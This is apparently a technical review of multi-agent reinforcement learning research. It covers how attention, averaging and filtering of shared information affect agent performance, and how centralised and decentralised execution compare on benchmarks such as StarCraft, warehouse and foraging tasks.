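Extra observations often lower the return that training reaches, but the cause could be the information itself or the way the network processes it. Experiments can separate the two by giving agents the same information and changing only how it enters the policy. If agents do badly with one form and well with another, the information itself did not cause the poor result. For a fair comparison, the two networks should receive the same information, be about the same size, and be tuned equally well.

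### The full state, an average and a weighted sum

Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *From Explicit Communication to Tacit Cooperation*, trained QMIX on the StarCraft map MMM2 and gave its agents one of three extra inputs, which the agents kept during execution. The first was the true state of the battle. The second was the average of the team's hidden states, the vectors in which each agent's recurrent network summarises what that agent has seen and done. The third was a weighted sum of teammates' hidden states, with weights from an attention mechanism.

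Compared with ordinary QMIX, the true state didn't help, the average helped a little, and the weighted sum helped a lot. Li and colleagues explain this with an example. Two units standing side by side should attack the same enemy, so they gain from knowing each other's plans, while a third unit outside their view matters much less to them.

Attention lets each agent decide whom to listen to. If hᵢ is agent i's hidden state and W_q and W_k are two learned matrices, the weight that agent i puts on teammate j is

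wᵢⱼ = exp(hⱼᵀ W_kᵀ W_q hᵢ) / Σ_{l≠i} exp(hₗᵀ W_kᵀ W_q hᵢ),

and the agent receives vᵢ = Σ_{j≠i} wᵢⱼhⱼ. The exponent is a score for how well teammate j's hidden state matches what agent i is looking for. Dividing by the sum makes the weights add up to 1. The network runs four such mechanisms in parallel and joins their outputs.

Suppose only one of an agent's nine teammates matters to its next decision, and the other eight teammates' hidden states vary independently. An average gives the useful teammate a weight of 11%, while the other eight together add noise of about 31% (√8/9) in the same units. If attention gives the useful teammate a score 3 points higher than the others, its weight rises to 72% and the noise falls to 10%. Later layers can't separate the useful part from the noise after averaging has mixed them.

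The average and the weighted sum draw on the same hidden states, so the gap between them is good evidence that form matters. The result for the true state is harder to interpret because the state includes enemies that nobody on the team can see but leaves out what teammates remember. It also gives positions relative to the centre of the map, while an agent's observation gives them relative to the agent. An agent that receives the state must find its own position and subtract it from the others before it can use them.

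Attention also made little difference on two easier maps, 5m_vs_6m and 2c_vs_64zg. A good form can make extra information harmless without making it useful.

### When a plain average wins

An average need not lose anything if the senders learn messages that survive averaging. Vanneste, Somers and colleagues (2023), in *Scalability of Message Encoding Techniques for Continuous Communication Learned with Multi-Agent*, tested this with a one-step game. Each agent privately receives one of two labels, which the game draws from a larger pool, and must say how many of the others have the same label. Agents send each other messages of 16 numbers, and each agent combines the messages it receives either by averaging them or by attention. These are the average rewards per agent, where 1 is perfect:

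| Agents | Labels in the pool | No messages | Average | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.379 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 16 | 0.379 | 0.999 | 0.941 |
| 3 | 24 | 0.379 | 0.993 | 0.847 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.149 | 0.930 | 0.858 |
| 16 | 3 | 0.073 | 0.564 | 0.492 |
| 24 | 3 | 0.065 | 0.381 | 0.363 |

Attention never performed best, although it can compute an average by giving every teammate the same score. With five runs per setting, the gaps at 16 and 24 labels are more than twice their standard error, but the gaps for the larger teams could be due to chance. Attention also learned more slowly, which Vanneste and colleagues had expected because it has three extra layers to train.

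Averaging messages suits this game unusually well. If each agent sends a vector with a 1 in its label's place and 0 elsewhere, the average gives the share of teammates with each label, which is almost the answer. When there were more labels than numbers in a message, the agents learned a different code. In a test with eight labels, they placed the labels along a curve in two dimensions, so that nearly every pair had its own midpoint. If the labels were evenly spaced on a straight line, labels 1 and 3 would have the same midpoint as two copies of label 2.

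Every message in this game matters, so attention has nothing to filter out and only adds parameters. Attention performed best on MMM2, where most teammates are irrelevant to an agent at any moment. Both results are consistent with filtering helping only when some of the information is irrelevant.

Even then, ordinary attention never ignores an input entirely, because its weights come from exponentials, which are never zero. *S2RL* (2022) gives an example in which a unit using ordinary attention still spread much of it over irrelevant entities. With sparse attention, which can assign a weight of exactly zero, the unit attended to only two entities. *S2RL* adds an auxiliary value function with sparse attention for each agent.

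### Rebuilding the attended information from local history

Li and colleagues then tried to get the benefit of attention without a communication channel. While the agents still communicate, a small network in each agent learns to predict the attended information vᵢ from the agent's own hidden state. The policy receives a mixture of the true information and the prediction v̂ᵢ,

v̄ᵢ = αv̂ᵢ + (1 − α)vᵢ,

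where α rises steadily from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the end. By then the policy uses only the prediction, and the agents can stop communicating. The training loss adds β times the squared prediction error to QMIX's usual loss, with β set to 3 or 5 depending on the map. Both parts of the loss also train the attention mechanism, so it learns to select information that is useful and that the agents can predict.

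Attended information was much easier to predict than the team average or the true state. This makes sense if attention favours nearby teammates, because an agent can see those teammates and shares much of their view. On the harder StarCraft maps, agents without a channel did about as well as agents that kept attention, and far better than ordinary QMIX. On the three SMACv2 maps, agents without a channel did better than agents with a working one.

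Since each agent computes v̂ᵢ from its own hidden state, the finished policy has no information that an ordinary QMIX agent lacks. Its advantage over QMIX must come from training. The prediction task gives the hidden state an extra target to learn from, and the agents train with good information before they have to act without it. The larger network may help as well.

Removing the channel gradually was important. Agents that communicated fully throughout training, and then had to rely on their predictions, learned less efficiently and performed worse in the end. A very large β also hurt performance. Too much pressure for accurate predictions can lead to information that is easy to predict only because it carries very little. Li and colleagues expect the method to fail when the agents' observations have nothing in common, since an agent then has nothing to predict from.

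### A network that treats teammates alike

A plain network that reads all the agents' observations as one long vector has to learn separately what each agent's block of numbers means. Reordering the agents also gives it a different input for the same situation, and eight agents can be ordered in 40,320 ways.

Xu and colleagues built a network that avoids this. It is permutation equivariant, which means that swapping two agents' inputs swaps their outputs and changes nothing else. If xᵢ is agent i's input to a layer and n is the number of agents, the layer's output for agent i is

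f(x)ᵢ = v(xᵢ) + tanh(u((1/n) Σⱼ xⱼ)),

where v and u are single linear layers that all agents share. The first term handles the agent's own features and the second adds a summary of the team. The tanh function keeps each number in the summary between −1 and 1, so the team can shift an agent's own features only by a limited amount. Xu and colleagues chose this bound to encourage the network to focus on local observations.

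Stacking layers makes the average more informative. In Simple Spread, for example, a first layer could compute whether each agent is close to a given landmark. Every agent can then learn from the next layer's average roughly what share of the team is already near that landmark.

Xu and colleagues tested the design by running QMIX with either this network or a plain one to control teams in Simple Spread. They removed teammates' positions from the individual observations, so the controller could locate every agent only by combining the agents' inputs. Both networks had three layers with 64 hidden units and no memory.

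| Agents | Numbers entering the plain network | Parameters, plain | Parameters, equivariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84 | 10,900 | 11,650 |
| 5 | 120 | 13,530 | 12,040 |
| 8 | 264 | 23,720 | 13,190 |

The equivariant network earned a higher reward than the plain network with all three team sizes. It had 7% more parameters with four agents but 44% fewer with eight, so parameter count can't explain its lead in every case. Each agent's input includes its identity number, which lets the equivariant network send two agents in the same position to different landmarks.

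The equivariant network also performed better, although it can represent fewer policies than the plain one. The plain network can treat every agent separately, while the equivariant network receives information about teammates only as averages. For example, four teammates in the corners of a room have the same average position as four in the middle. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their network cannot approximate every equivariant function. But every agent's experience trains the same weights, which gives the network several times as many examples per parameter.

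The evidence for the average and the tanh bound comes from a separate exercise in which networks had to add a team statistic to each agent's own number. Xu and colleagues compared averages, sums and maxima, with and without tanh, for teams of 5, 10 and 20, using three seeds:

| Statistic to add | Best network |
|---|---|
| Average | Average with tanh |
| Sum | Average without tanh |
| Maximum | Maximum with tanh |
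| A mixture of all three | Average with tanh |

The chosen design is a sensible default. But this exercise has no actions, rewards or exploration, so it can't test whether the bound protects a learning team from distracting teammates, which was the reason for adding the bound.

### One summary of the team, filtered for each agent

Guan and colleagues' method, MASIA, filters the messages after combining them. It uses attention to turn all agents' observations into one summary z. A "focusing network" then gives agent i a weight between 0 and 1 for each number in the summary, and the agent receives the element-wise product wᵢ ⊗ z along with its own observation. The focusing network therefore weights features of the summary, whereas ordinary attention weights teammates. In a Traffic Junction run, two cars that had moved away from the junction ended up with almost the same weights, so the filter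 seems to respond to an agent's situation.

To shape the summary z, the network is also trained to reconstruct the true state from z and to predict future values of z from the agents' actions. When Guan and colleagues dropped both training tasks, some runs failed to solve the harder version of Hallway, a task in which agents in separate corridors must reach a goal at the same moment.

Their tests on fixed datasets are especially useful here. With a fixed dataset, every method learns from identical experience, so a slightly worse policy can't fall further behind by gathering worse data. Guan and colleagues recorded five datasets per task, from expert play to the early attempts of a learning team. They then trained each method with the same offline algorithm, ICQ, which avoids overrating actions that are missing from the data. These are the scores out of 100, averaged over the five datasets:

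| Task | No messages | All messages, unfiltered | Attention (TarMAC) | MASIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | 0.4 | 94.6 | 94.3 | 98.3 |
| Hallway, agents in groups | 1.3 | 71.1 | 75.1 | 90.0 |
| Foraging, 6 agents, 11×11 grid | 77.6 | 73.8 | 84.6 | 85.5 |
| Foraging, 10 agents, 20×20 grid | 45.3 | 40.9 | 49.8 | 51.9 |

In foraging, agents that received every message unfiltered scored below agents that received none, while agents that filtered the same messages scored above both. This held in all ten foraging datasets when agents filtered with MASIA, and in nine when they used TarMAC. In the tenth, TarMAC scored 44.8 and agents without messages scored 45.1. The standard deviations are mostly between 10 and 16 points, so no single dataset would be convincing, and the ten aren't independent because they come from only two tasks. Still, this is the clearest case in which the same messages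 hurt in one form and help in another.

In Hallway, unfiltered messages were far better than none, and attention added little. Guan and colleagues attribute this to the low redundancy in agents' observations in that task. TarMAC has no reconstruction or prediction task, but in foraging its gain over unfiltered messages was most of MASIA's. In grouped Hallway, TarMAC gained only 4 points, compared with MASIA's 19. Filtering was probably enough for foraging, while Hallway needed something more, perhaps those extra training tasks.

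*Complementary Attention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) filters an agent's view before summarising it. Attention weights rank units and objects by how much they contribute to the agent's decision. The method strengthens attention to the top-ranked ones with features learned by predicting the agent's actions. It compresses the rest into brief messages, so the agent keeps some information about them. *Dynamic Sight Range Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes a global coach that supplies these messages. Predicting actions favours things that the agent's own actions affect. That is a reasonable guide in a battle but a poor one in a warehouse, where a robot may need to know which shelf a teammate is heading for even though it can't influence that choice.

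More recent work suggests that filtering messages one by one still leaves useless features in the combined result. Sun, Wang and He (2025), in *Revisiting Communication Efficiency in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from the Dimensional Analysis*, took trained agents on a hard StarCraft map and set random parts of their combined messages to zero, without retraining. Some of the altered agents won more often than the originals.

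That result is weaker than it looks, because they tested many random deletions on only a few battles each. For a team that wins 80% of its battles, a win rate measured over 32 battles has a standard error of 7 points. If 20 deletions had no effect, the best of them would still appear to raise the win rate by about 13 points.

Their method, DRMAC, offers better evidence. It learns a mask much like the focusing network's and adds a penalty that discourages two features from carrying the same information. Adding DRMAC improved MASIA, TarMAC and a method that filters messages before sending them. All the messages stayed available, so the gain came from how the receivers processed them or from the extra network and training loss. Removing either the mask or the penalty reduced performance on the map where they tested this.

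### Cutting the messages themselves

Even if agents filter the messages they receive, the team still has to send all of them. *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts TarMAC, which weights the messages an agent receives, with ATOC, which decides whether an agent should communicate before grouping it with others nearby. The survey warns that selection takes a lot of computation. With attention between every pair, for instance, ten agents need 90 scores per step and a hundred agents need 9,900.

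In *M2I2* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2025), each agent ranks the numbers in its own observation by importance, sends the top k and replaces the others with zeros. The receivers combine the messages and learn to reconstruct the full state from them. Hiding the least important numbers worked better than hiding parts at random. This shows that the choice of numbers matters, but the comparison changes the information agents receive as well as its form.

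Agents don't easily learn to communicate less on their own. *MUTE* (2026) gave agents the option of sending an empty message, but they still communicated nearly 100% of the time. When the whole team shares one delayed reward, an agent gets almost no credit for withholding one useless message. Penalising every message reduced communication but also slowed learning. *MUTE* instead makes agents unlearn messages after comparing what happens with and without them. This kept win rates competitive and produced the lowest communication rate of the methods compared. Many of the original messages were therefore unnecessary.

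Compression is less drastic, because the receiver still gets an approximate version of the whole message. *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) compresses messages with the discrete cosine transform, which is also used in JPEG images, and restores them to full size on arrival, so the networks don't have to change. Agents still benefited from compressed messages in tasks that needed communication.

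Most of these methods assume that messages arrive immediately. *Communication Gain and Delay Cost Under Cross-Timestep Delays in Cooperative Multi-Agent* (2026) lists 20 methods for selective communication and notes that most of them ignore delays or don't model how useful an old message still is. A filter may wrongly select a teammate's position as relevant if that position is five steps old.

### Agents that suddenly see more or less

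The form of the input also affects what happens when the amount of information changes after training. In *TACTIC*, Yu, Mishra and colleagues (2025) trained teams on SMACv2 with sight ranges of 0.2, 1 or 5 times the normal one, then tested them at other ranges. On a map with five Terran units, teams trained at 0.2 times the normal range and tested at 5 times won less than 10% of their battles with any of four standard methods, including TarMAC and QMIX with attention. The TACTIC team won 41%.

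Extra sight can do this much damage because weights on inputs that were always zero in training stay close to their random starting values, so they pass noise to the rest of the network when those inputs become nonzero. Reducing sight also hurt the standard methods, since a policy that relies on information about distant units has nothing to replace it with.

Before any reinforcement learning, TACTIC trains two networks on recorded play, one that writes messages and one that combines them with the agent's own observation. Training pushes the combined result towards a representation of the full state from that agent's point of view. It also masks observations at random sight ranges, so the networks train on both short and long views. TACTIC then freezes both networks and trains QMIX on top. The policy learned at least as fast as ordinary QMIX, and noticeably faster at the shortest sight range.

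Five seeds and a gap of over 30 points make the result hard to dismiss, but the comparison favours TACTIC because its communication networks trained on many sight ranges, while the four rival methods trained on only one. Training the rivals on random ranges would show how much of the gap comes from the state-like representation and how much from the variety of sight ranges in training.

### Equal inputs, size and tuning

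None of the comparisons meets all three conditions for a fair test. Xu and colleagues come closest with four agents, where the two networks receive identical inputs and differ in size by only 7%. Both networks used the same training settings, but these came from earlier benchmarks of decentralised algorithms. Xu and colleagues did not tune the settings separately for the plain centralised network, and a different learning rate or a wider hidden layer might have narrowed the gap.

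Vanneste and colleagues gave both encoders identical messages and ran a grid search for each setting. The attention encoder performed worse despite having more parameters, so a lack of capacity can't explain the result. Li and colleagues fine-tuned their baselines, but attention uses matrices that averaging doesn't need, so network size could still affect their comparison. For MASIA, DRMAC and TACTIC, the extra training tasks confound the comparison more than network size does. An unfiltered network that also had to reconstruct the state might do much better, and without that control we can't tell how much of their advantage comes from filtering.

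## Centralised and decentralised algorithms compared on standard benchmarks

The simplest way to compare centralised and decentralised execution is to train one algorithm twice, once with agents that act on their own observations and once with agents that act on everyone's. Santos, Carvalho and colleagues (2022), in *Centralized Training with Hybrid Execution in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, did this with IQL, QMIX, IPPO and MAPPO, using recurrent networks throughout. In the centralised version, each agent receives all the observations joined end to end, both during training and afterwards. These are the average returns for two of the algorithms over three training runs (higher is better):

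| Task | QMIX, own view | QMIX, all views | MAPPO, own view | MAPPO, all views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Spread | −380.2 | −373.8 | −401.8 | −404.8 |
| LBF, 15×15, relative positions | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| LBF, 8×8, absolute positions | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| LBF, 15×15, absolute positions | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Speaker-Listener | −24.9 | −23.9 | −59.6 | −25.0 |
| HearSee | −62.2 | −23.6 | −70.5 | −25.7 |
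| SpreadXY, 2 agents | −177.8 | −138.6 | −212.6 | −160.8 |
| SpreadXY, 4 agents | −1132.6 | −796.9 | −1116.9 | −832.8 |
| SpreadBlindfold | −416.1 | −376.4 | −420.3 | −404.5 |

Sharing observations made almost no difference on the first three tasks. In Simple Spread and the ordinary 15×15 foraging task, the 95% confidence intervals of the two versions overlap for all four algorithms. Agents in Simple Spread already see where everyone is, so they have little to learn from each other. The joined observations didn't hurt either, but these teams have only two or three agents, so sharing adds little input.

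The foraging result is more surprising, because each agent sees only two cells in every direction and could use a teammate's help to find food. But a message such as "food two cells to my left" is useless to a teammate that doesn't know where the sender is. When Santos and colleagues gave agents their absolute positions on the grid, sharing observations raised the return by about 0.1 with every algorithm. On the smaller 8×8 grid, sharing still didn't raise the return, probably because an agent sees up to 25 of the 64 cells by itself.

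The standard tasks gave agents little reason to share observations, so Santos and colleagues built tasks that gave them more. In HearSee, one agent knows the landmark's position but not its own, while the other sees both agents but not the landmark. In SpreadXY, one agent sees only horizontal positions and the other only vertical ones. In SpreadBlindfold, three agents play Simple Spread without seeing each other. Agents that shared all their observations earned higher returns than agents with separate views on all three tasks, with all four algorithms.

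We should expect sharing observations to help when a designer hides information that the agents need. In SpreadBlindfold, sharing recovers the hidden information and brings QMIX to −376.4, close to the −380.2 it earns on ordinary Simple Spread without sharing. In Speaker-Listener, however, QMIX agents did almost as well without sharing as with it, because the speaker learned to signal the goal.

### When some messages get lost

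Santos and colleagues also study the cases between no sharing and full sharing, which they call hybrid execution. They add a matrix C to the Dec-POMDP, where the entry pᵢⱼ is the probability that agent i receives agent j's observation at a given step. Execution is decentralised when C is the identity matrix and centralised when every entry is 1. In the main experiments, the environment draws a single probability p between 0 and 1 for all pairs of agents at the start of each episode, and the agents do not observe it.

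A policy that trained with perfect communication has never had to act without its teammates' data. One remedy is to drop messages at random during training. Another is their method, MARO, in which a recurrent network learns to predict how every agent's observation will change from one step to the next. If a message fails to arrive, the receiver fills the gap with its own prediction and keeps predicting from there. These are the returns for QMIX when p varies:

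| Task | Own view only | Trained on full sharing, zeros for lost messages | Trained with random losses | MARO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker-Listener | −24.9 | −40.5 | −25.2 | −25.1 |
| HearSee | −62.2 | −67.4 | −29.2 | −28.8 |
| SpreadXY, 2 agents | −177.8 | −201.2 | −157.2 | −145.7 |
| SpreadXY, 4 agents | −1132.6 | −1146.4 | −1024.6 | −850.0 |
| SpreadBlindfold | −416.1 | −407.3 | −401.4 | −382.3 |
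| LBF, 15×15, absolute positions | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.44 |

On five of the six tasks, the team that trained with full sharing and then lost messages did worse than the team that never shared. MARO recovered most of the benefit of sharing except in foraging, where it did worse than agents without communication. When Santos and colleagues combined MARO with randomly dropped messages during training, the foraging return rose to 0.60.

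The experiments assume that every message arrives at the first step. This helps a lot in HearSee because the landmark doesn't move and one message gives its position for the whole episode. A team whose channel might fail from the start could do much worse.

### Adding the team's observations to an existing algorithm

Xu and colleagues tested full sharing on larger teams. In four algorithms with decentralised execution, they replaced the agents' networks with their equivariant network, which reads every agent's observations, and kept each algorithm's mixer or critic. The algorithms were QMIX, MAPPO, QPLEX (a relative of QMIX with a less restrictive mixer) and MAA2C (a simpler relative of MAPPO). Each agent still chooses its action from its own output, so the comparison mostly tests the effect of what agents observe and does not test choosing actions jointly. The new network has at most twice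 as many weights as the one it replaces, and only about 13% more in the warehouse.

These are the scores of the best of five trained teams for the two value-based algorithms, as win rates in percent for StarCraft and as returns for the other tasks:

| Task | QMIX | QMIX, centralised | QPLEX | QPLEX, centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 6h_vs_8z | 42.8 | 61.3 | 0.0 | 57.5 |
| StarCraft, 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 65.9 | 75.9 | 77.5 | 84.4 |
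| StarCraft, 27m_vs_30m | 99.4 | 97.8 | 99.4 | 97.5 |
| StarCraft, corridor | 93.1 | 98.1 | 82.5 | 96.3 |
| Spread, 4 agents | −833 | −733 | −893 | −725 |
| Spread, 5 agents | −1,732 | −1,404 | −1,694 | −1,392 |
| Spread, 8 agents | −6,425 | −5,992 | −6,424 | −5,466 |
| RWARE, smallest map, 4 robots | 21.5 | 27.4 | 23.2 | 44.6 |
| RWARE, next size up, 4 robots | 3.6 | 5.9 | 3.8 | 16.5 |

Centralised teams won more StarCraft battles than decentralised teams on three of the four maps. On the fourth, 27m_vs_30m, both won almost every battle, though the centralised teams learned faster early on. Training took 7% to 22% longer on the four maps when teams read all the observations.

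The gains in Spread come with a large caveat, because Xu and colleagues again hid teammates from the individual agents, which favours centralised execution as SpreadBlindfold does. Santos and colleagues found no gain from sharing when agents had the ordinary observations. The centralised advantage grows with team size in absolute terms, as Xu and colleagues suggest, but not in relative terms. The best improvement for each team size cuts the penalty by 19% with four or five agents and by 15% with eight.

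The robots in the warehouse keep their usual 3×3 view, so the gains there are more informative. Xu and colleagues report that QPLEX and MAPPO improve by over 200% on the smallest map. The best QPLEX teams improve less, from 23.2 to 44.6 deliveries, or 92%.

Even 92% seems hard to square with the sight-range experiments, in which two robots learned well with the 3×3 view and badly with an 11×11 one. But the two experiments differ in several ways:

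- **Team size.** Xu and colleagues used four robots and the "hard" setting, which keeps fewer shelves on request at a time. Robots are then more likely to chase the same shelf or block each other.
- **Form of the input.** The longer sight range gave each robot hundreds of extra numbers, whereas the equivariant network adds only a summary of the team.
- **Training length.** Xu and colleagues trained for 40 million steps. In the foraging experiments, agents with longer views were still behind after two million steps and overtook the others later.

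Nobody has varied these factors one at a time. The results also don't strictly conflict, since a 3×3 view can be best for a robot that learns alone and a team of such robots can still gain from sharing.

### The Multi-Agent Transformer and Sable

The Multi-Agent Transformer (MAT) shares observations among agents, as Xu and colleagues' network does, but also chooses their actions jointly, one agent at a time. Sable (2025) chooses actions the same way but replaces attention with retention, in which the influence of older inputs decays. Retention lets it remember earlier steps efficiently, even with many agents.

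Li, Xie and Lu (2025), in *Multi-Agent Guided Policy Optimization*, ran both on 43 tasks, with MAPPO as a decentralised baseline. They trained every method for 20 million steps with ten seeds. Besides tasks that have appeared already, the set includes SMAX, a fast reimplementation of the StarCraft battles, and Connector, in which agents on a grid each head for their own target and leave trails that nobody can cross. In CoordSum, agents have to pick numbers that add up to a target. Averaging the results within each benchmark gives:

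| Benchmark | Tasks | MAPPO | MAT | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LBF | 7 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| SMAX | 10 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Connector | 4 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Simple Spread | 3 | −23.8 | −27.3 | −18.2 |
| RWARE | 15 | 8.8 | 11.2 | 13.8 |
| CoordSum | 4 | 146 | 75 | 89 |

Sable and MAT are both centralised methods that use every agent's observations and choose the agents' actions one at a time. Sable scored higher than MAPPO, which is decentralised, on 28 of the 43 tasks, lower on 7 and the same on 8. MAT scored higher than MAPPO on only 19, lower on 21 and the same on 3. Some of these differences are as small as 0.01.

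Centralised methods have their most consistent advantage in the warehouse benchmark. Sable beat MAPPO on all 15 tasks, although one margin was only 3.76 to 3.73, and MAT beat MAPPO on 13. In foraging, every method scores near the maximum, so the results don't show which is better. The StarCraft gap comes mainly from three maps. On 10m_vs_11m, for example, Sable won 83% of battles and MAPPO 39%. On a SMACv2 map with ten units a side, where the units vary from battle to battle, MAPPO won 76% and Sable 65%.

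Sable's lead in Simple Spread is surprising, since Santos and colleagues found no benefit from sharing observations there. Choosing actions jointly could explain part of it, because when two agents are equally close to two landmarks, the second can see which one the first has picked. But MAT's agents can do this too, and MAT did worse than MAPPO with five and ten agents, so Sable's memory or some other feature of its network probably accounts for part of the lead.

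The strength of the decentralised baseline also matters. In the hard setting of the second warehouse size, Xu and colleagues' QPLEX made 3.8 deliveries without sharing, whereas Li and colleagues' MAPPO made 9.4 after half as much training. The two groups used different software, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but a fourfold improvement over QPLEX would be a much smaller improvement over MAPPO.

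### Can joint choice explain the gains?

CoordSum tests little besides how well agents coordinate their choices. At each of 100 steps, all agents see the same target number and the step count, and each picks an integer. The team earns nothing if the integers don't add up to the target. If they do, the team earns 1 when an opponent correctly guesses the first agent's number and 2 when the guess is wrong. The opponent guesses the number the first agent has picked most often for that target.

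MAPPO beat MAT and Sable on all four versions of the task, and with eight agents it scored 127 against Sable's 29. All agents receive the same observations, so the centralised methods' only extra information is the choices of earlier agents. This should help, because the last agent can choose whatever completes the sum. But the agents can do well without choosing jointly, by agreeing on a different way to split the target at each step, which gets the sum right and makes their choices hard for the opponent to predict. It remains unclear why the sequential methods learned the task so badly.

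Formanek, Mahjoub and colleagues (2025), in *Oryx*, found the reverse in a small maze. Two agents each pick a colour, see once which side of the maze has which colour, and then walk to their goals without getting in each other's way. The team earns 1 only if both arrive, which requires them to have picked different colours. Oryx, a version of Sable that learns from recorded play, scored 0.99 with one dataset and 0.94 with another. Without sequential action selection, it scored 0 with both.

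Agents that learn only from recordings can't practise together. If the data contain both "green, orange" and "orange, green", each agent may learn that either colour is fine, and half the time they will pick the same one. That alone would give a score of about 0.5, so the agents must also have failed somewhere else, perhaps at the junction where one has to give way. The test shows that choosing actions jointly can determine whether a team succeeds or fails, at least when agents learn from fixed data. Agents trained online could settle on a convention by trial and error.

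Formanek and colleagues also tested Oryx on Connector with up to 50 agents. With few agents, it was only slightly better than MAICQ, an offline method with decentralised execution. From about 23 agents, Oryx came close to the performance of the Sable team that produced the data, while MAICQ reached about a quarter of it. But Sable's agents act in sequence, and agents that act separately may be unable to copy what they did. Oryx and MAICQ also differ in their memory and training loss, so choosing actions jointly isn't the only possible cause of the gap.

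### Training together, then acting alone

If centralised agents do better mainly because they learn better, a team could use centralised execution during training and drop it afterwards. The share of the gain that is lost would show how much came from information that agents need when they act.

Decentralised agents often fail when they directly copy a centralised team. In an example from Li and colleagues, three agents must pick numbers that sum to 10. Under a centralised teacher, the first agent picks 3 or 4 at random, the second always picks 3, and the third picks whichever number completes the sum. Decentralised agents that copy this teacher can't see each other's choices, so the first and third each pick 3 or 4 at random and the team succeeds only half the time.

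Their method, MAGPO, keeps the teacher close to what separate agents can do. It repeats four steps:

1. A centralised policy that chooses actions in turn, called the guider, collects experience.
2. The guider improves its return with an ordinary reinforcement learning update.
3. The decentralised agents move towards the improved guider.
4. The guider returns to the policy that the decentralised agents now have.

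Li and colleagues prove that the agents' return never falls from one round to the next if every agent sees the full state and the updates are exact. In the practical version, the guider may differ slightly from the agents, but the probability it gives each action must stay within a factor δ of the probability they give it. A tight limit worked better in one CoordSum task, where the guider tends to learn behaviour that agents acting separately can't reproduce, and a looser limit worked better in a warehouse task.

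The averages are for Sable, agents trained only to copy a Sable teacher, and agents trained using MAGPO with a Sable guider. Only Sable uses every agent's observations when choosing actions.

| Tasks | MAPPO | Sable | Plain copy | MAGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWARE, smallest map, 4 robots (2 tasks) | 22.7 | 37.3 | 12.9 | 25.8 |
| RWARE, all others (13 tasks) | 6.7 | 10.2 | 6.6 | 10.4 |
| SMAX (10 tasks) | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
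| Connector (4 tasks) | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Simple Spread (3 tasks) | −23.8 | −18.2 | −22.3 | −21.8 |
| CoordSum (4 tasks) | 146 | 89 | 58 | 149 |

In StarCraft, Connector and most of the warehouse tasks, the decentralised agents outperformed MAPPO by as much as Sable did. Local observations were evidently enough to match Sable on these tasks, and its advantage over MAPPO came from better training. The decentralised agents kept only about a fifth of Sable's lead with four robots in the smallest warehouse, and about a third in Simple Spread.

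Xu and colleagues also found large gains from sharing among four robots in the smallest warehouse. With two robots on that map, MAGPO's agents nearly matched Sable on one task (19.7 against 21.2 deliveries) and slightly beat it on the other (16.6 against 15.9). This supports crowding, rather than team size alone, as the explanation, because four robots in the larger warehouses showed no such gap. A better training method might still close the gap, since MAGPO doesn't necessarily find the best local policy.

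Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Centralized Training with Decentralized Execution Framework Centralized Enough for MARL?*, give up communication late in training. In their method, CADP, agents exchange advice through attention for the first three quarters or so of a StarCraft run. A new term in the loss then pushes each agent's attention weights towards 1 for itself and 0 for everyone else, until it can act alone. These are the win rates of the finished decentralised teams over five runs:

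| Algorithm | 5m_vs_6m, without → with CADP | corridor | 3s5z_vs_3s6z |
|---|---|---|---|
| VDN | 0.54 → 0.66 | 0.65 → 0.72 | 0.25 → 0.85 |
| QMIX | 0.43 → 0.68 | 0.70 → 0.84 | 0.24 → 0.93 |
| QPLEX | 0.57 → 0.73 | 0.20 → 0.37 | 0.08 → 0.96 |
| MAPPO | 0.85 → 0.97 | 0.96 → 0.98 | 0.35 → 0.90 |

Before pruning, CADP's agents won almost no battles if they had to act alone. Afterwards, they did about as well as the version with communication. The same was true on 3s5z_vs_3s6z when Zhou and colleagues cut the sight range from 9 to 5 or 0. The near-equality is partly built in, however, because by then agents in the version with communication make little use of each other's information. The decentralised agents also ended far ahead of the same algorithms without CADP, which is better evidence for the method.

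In Zhou and colleagues' Google Research Football experiments, each player's observation already contains as much information as the full state, so advice from teammates adds nothing new. CADP still clearly beat QMIX in both tasks. Two methods in which agents copy a teacher that normally has more information did not, presumably because the teachers had no extra information here. CADP's gain must therefore come from its richer network or from how the agents learn together.

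In *CtoD-MAT*, by Takayama and Fujita, all agents at first choose in turn, as in MAT. During training, a schedule moves them one at a time into a group that acts on local observations alone, and a small network picks which agents stay in the centralised group. One decoder can serve both groups because the first agent in MAT's sequence, like a decentralised agent, has no earlier choices to condition on.

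The final decentralised teams had a median win rate of 98.4% on 6h_vs_8z, compared with 87.5% for MAPPO, and 88.3% on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, compared with 78.1%. The two methods tied on MMM2. Takayama and Fujita didn't report the centralised version's results on these maps, so it's unclear how much of its performance the decentralised teams retained.

### A signal every few steps

Lee, Sathish and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that better training can't replace information that a team needs while it acts. They focus on warehouses, cloud computing and similar systems in which an operator already monitors everything. If objectives shift or a bottleneck appears, agents with only local views can't reorganise, which Lee and colleagues call the recoverability gap. They propose a coordinator that sees the team's state and sends each agent a role, a goal or another high-level signal every k steps.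 Between signals, the agents act on their own observations.

If k is very large, the agents get one assignment at the start and act independently afterwards. Even with k = 1, the arrangement differs from a single controller unless the signals specify the exact actions.

In Lee and colleagues' first example, N identical agents each choose one of N lanes. An agent alone in its lane earns 1, and an agent that shares a lane loses c. Agents that can't tell themselves apart can do no better than choose at random, which leaves each one alone with probability q = (1 − 1/N)^(N−1). With four agents and c = 1, q is 0.42, so each agent earns −0.16 on average, whereas each would earn 1 if a coordinator assigned the lanes. In large teams choosing at random, about 63% of agents collide. Lee and colleagues concede that the problem disappears if the agents are numbered and agree that agent 1 takes lane 1,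 agent 2 takes lane 2, and so on.

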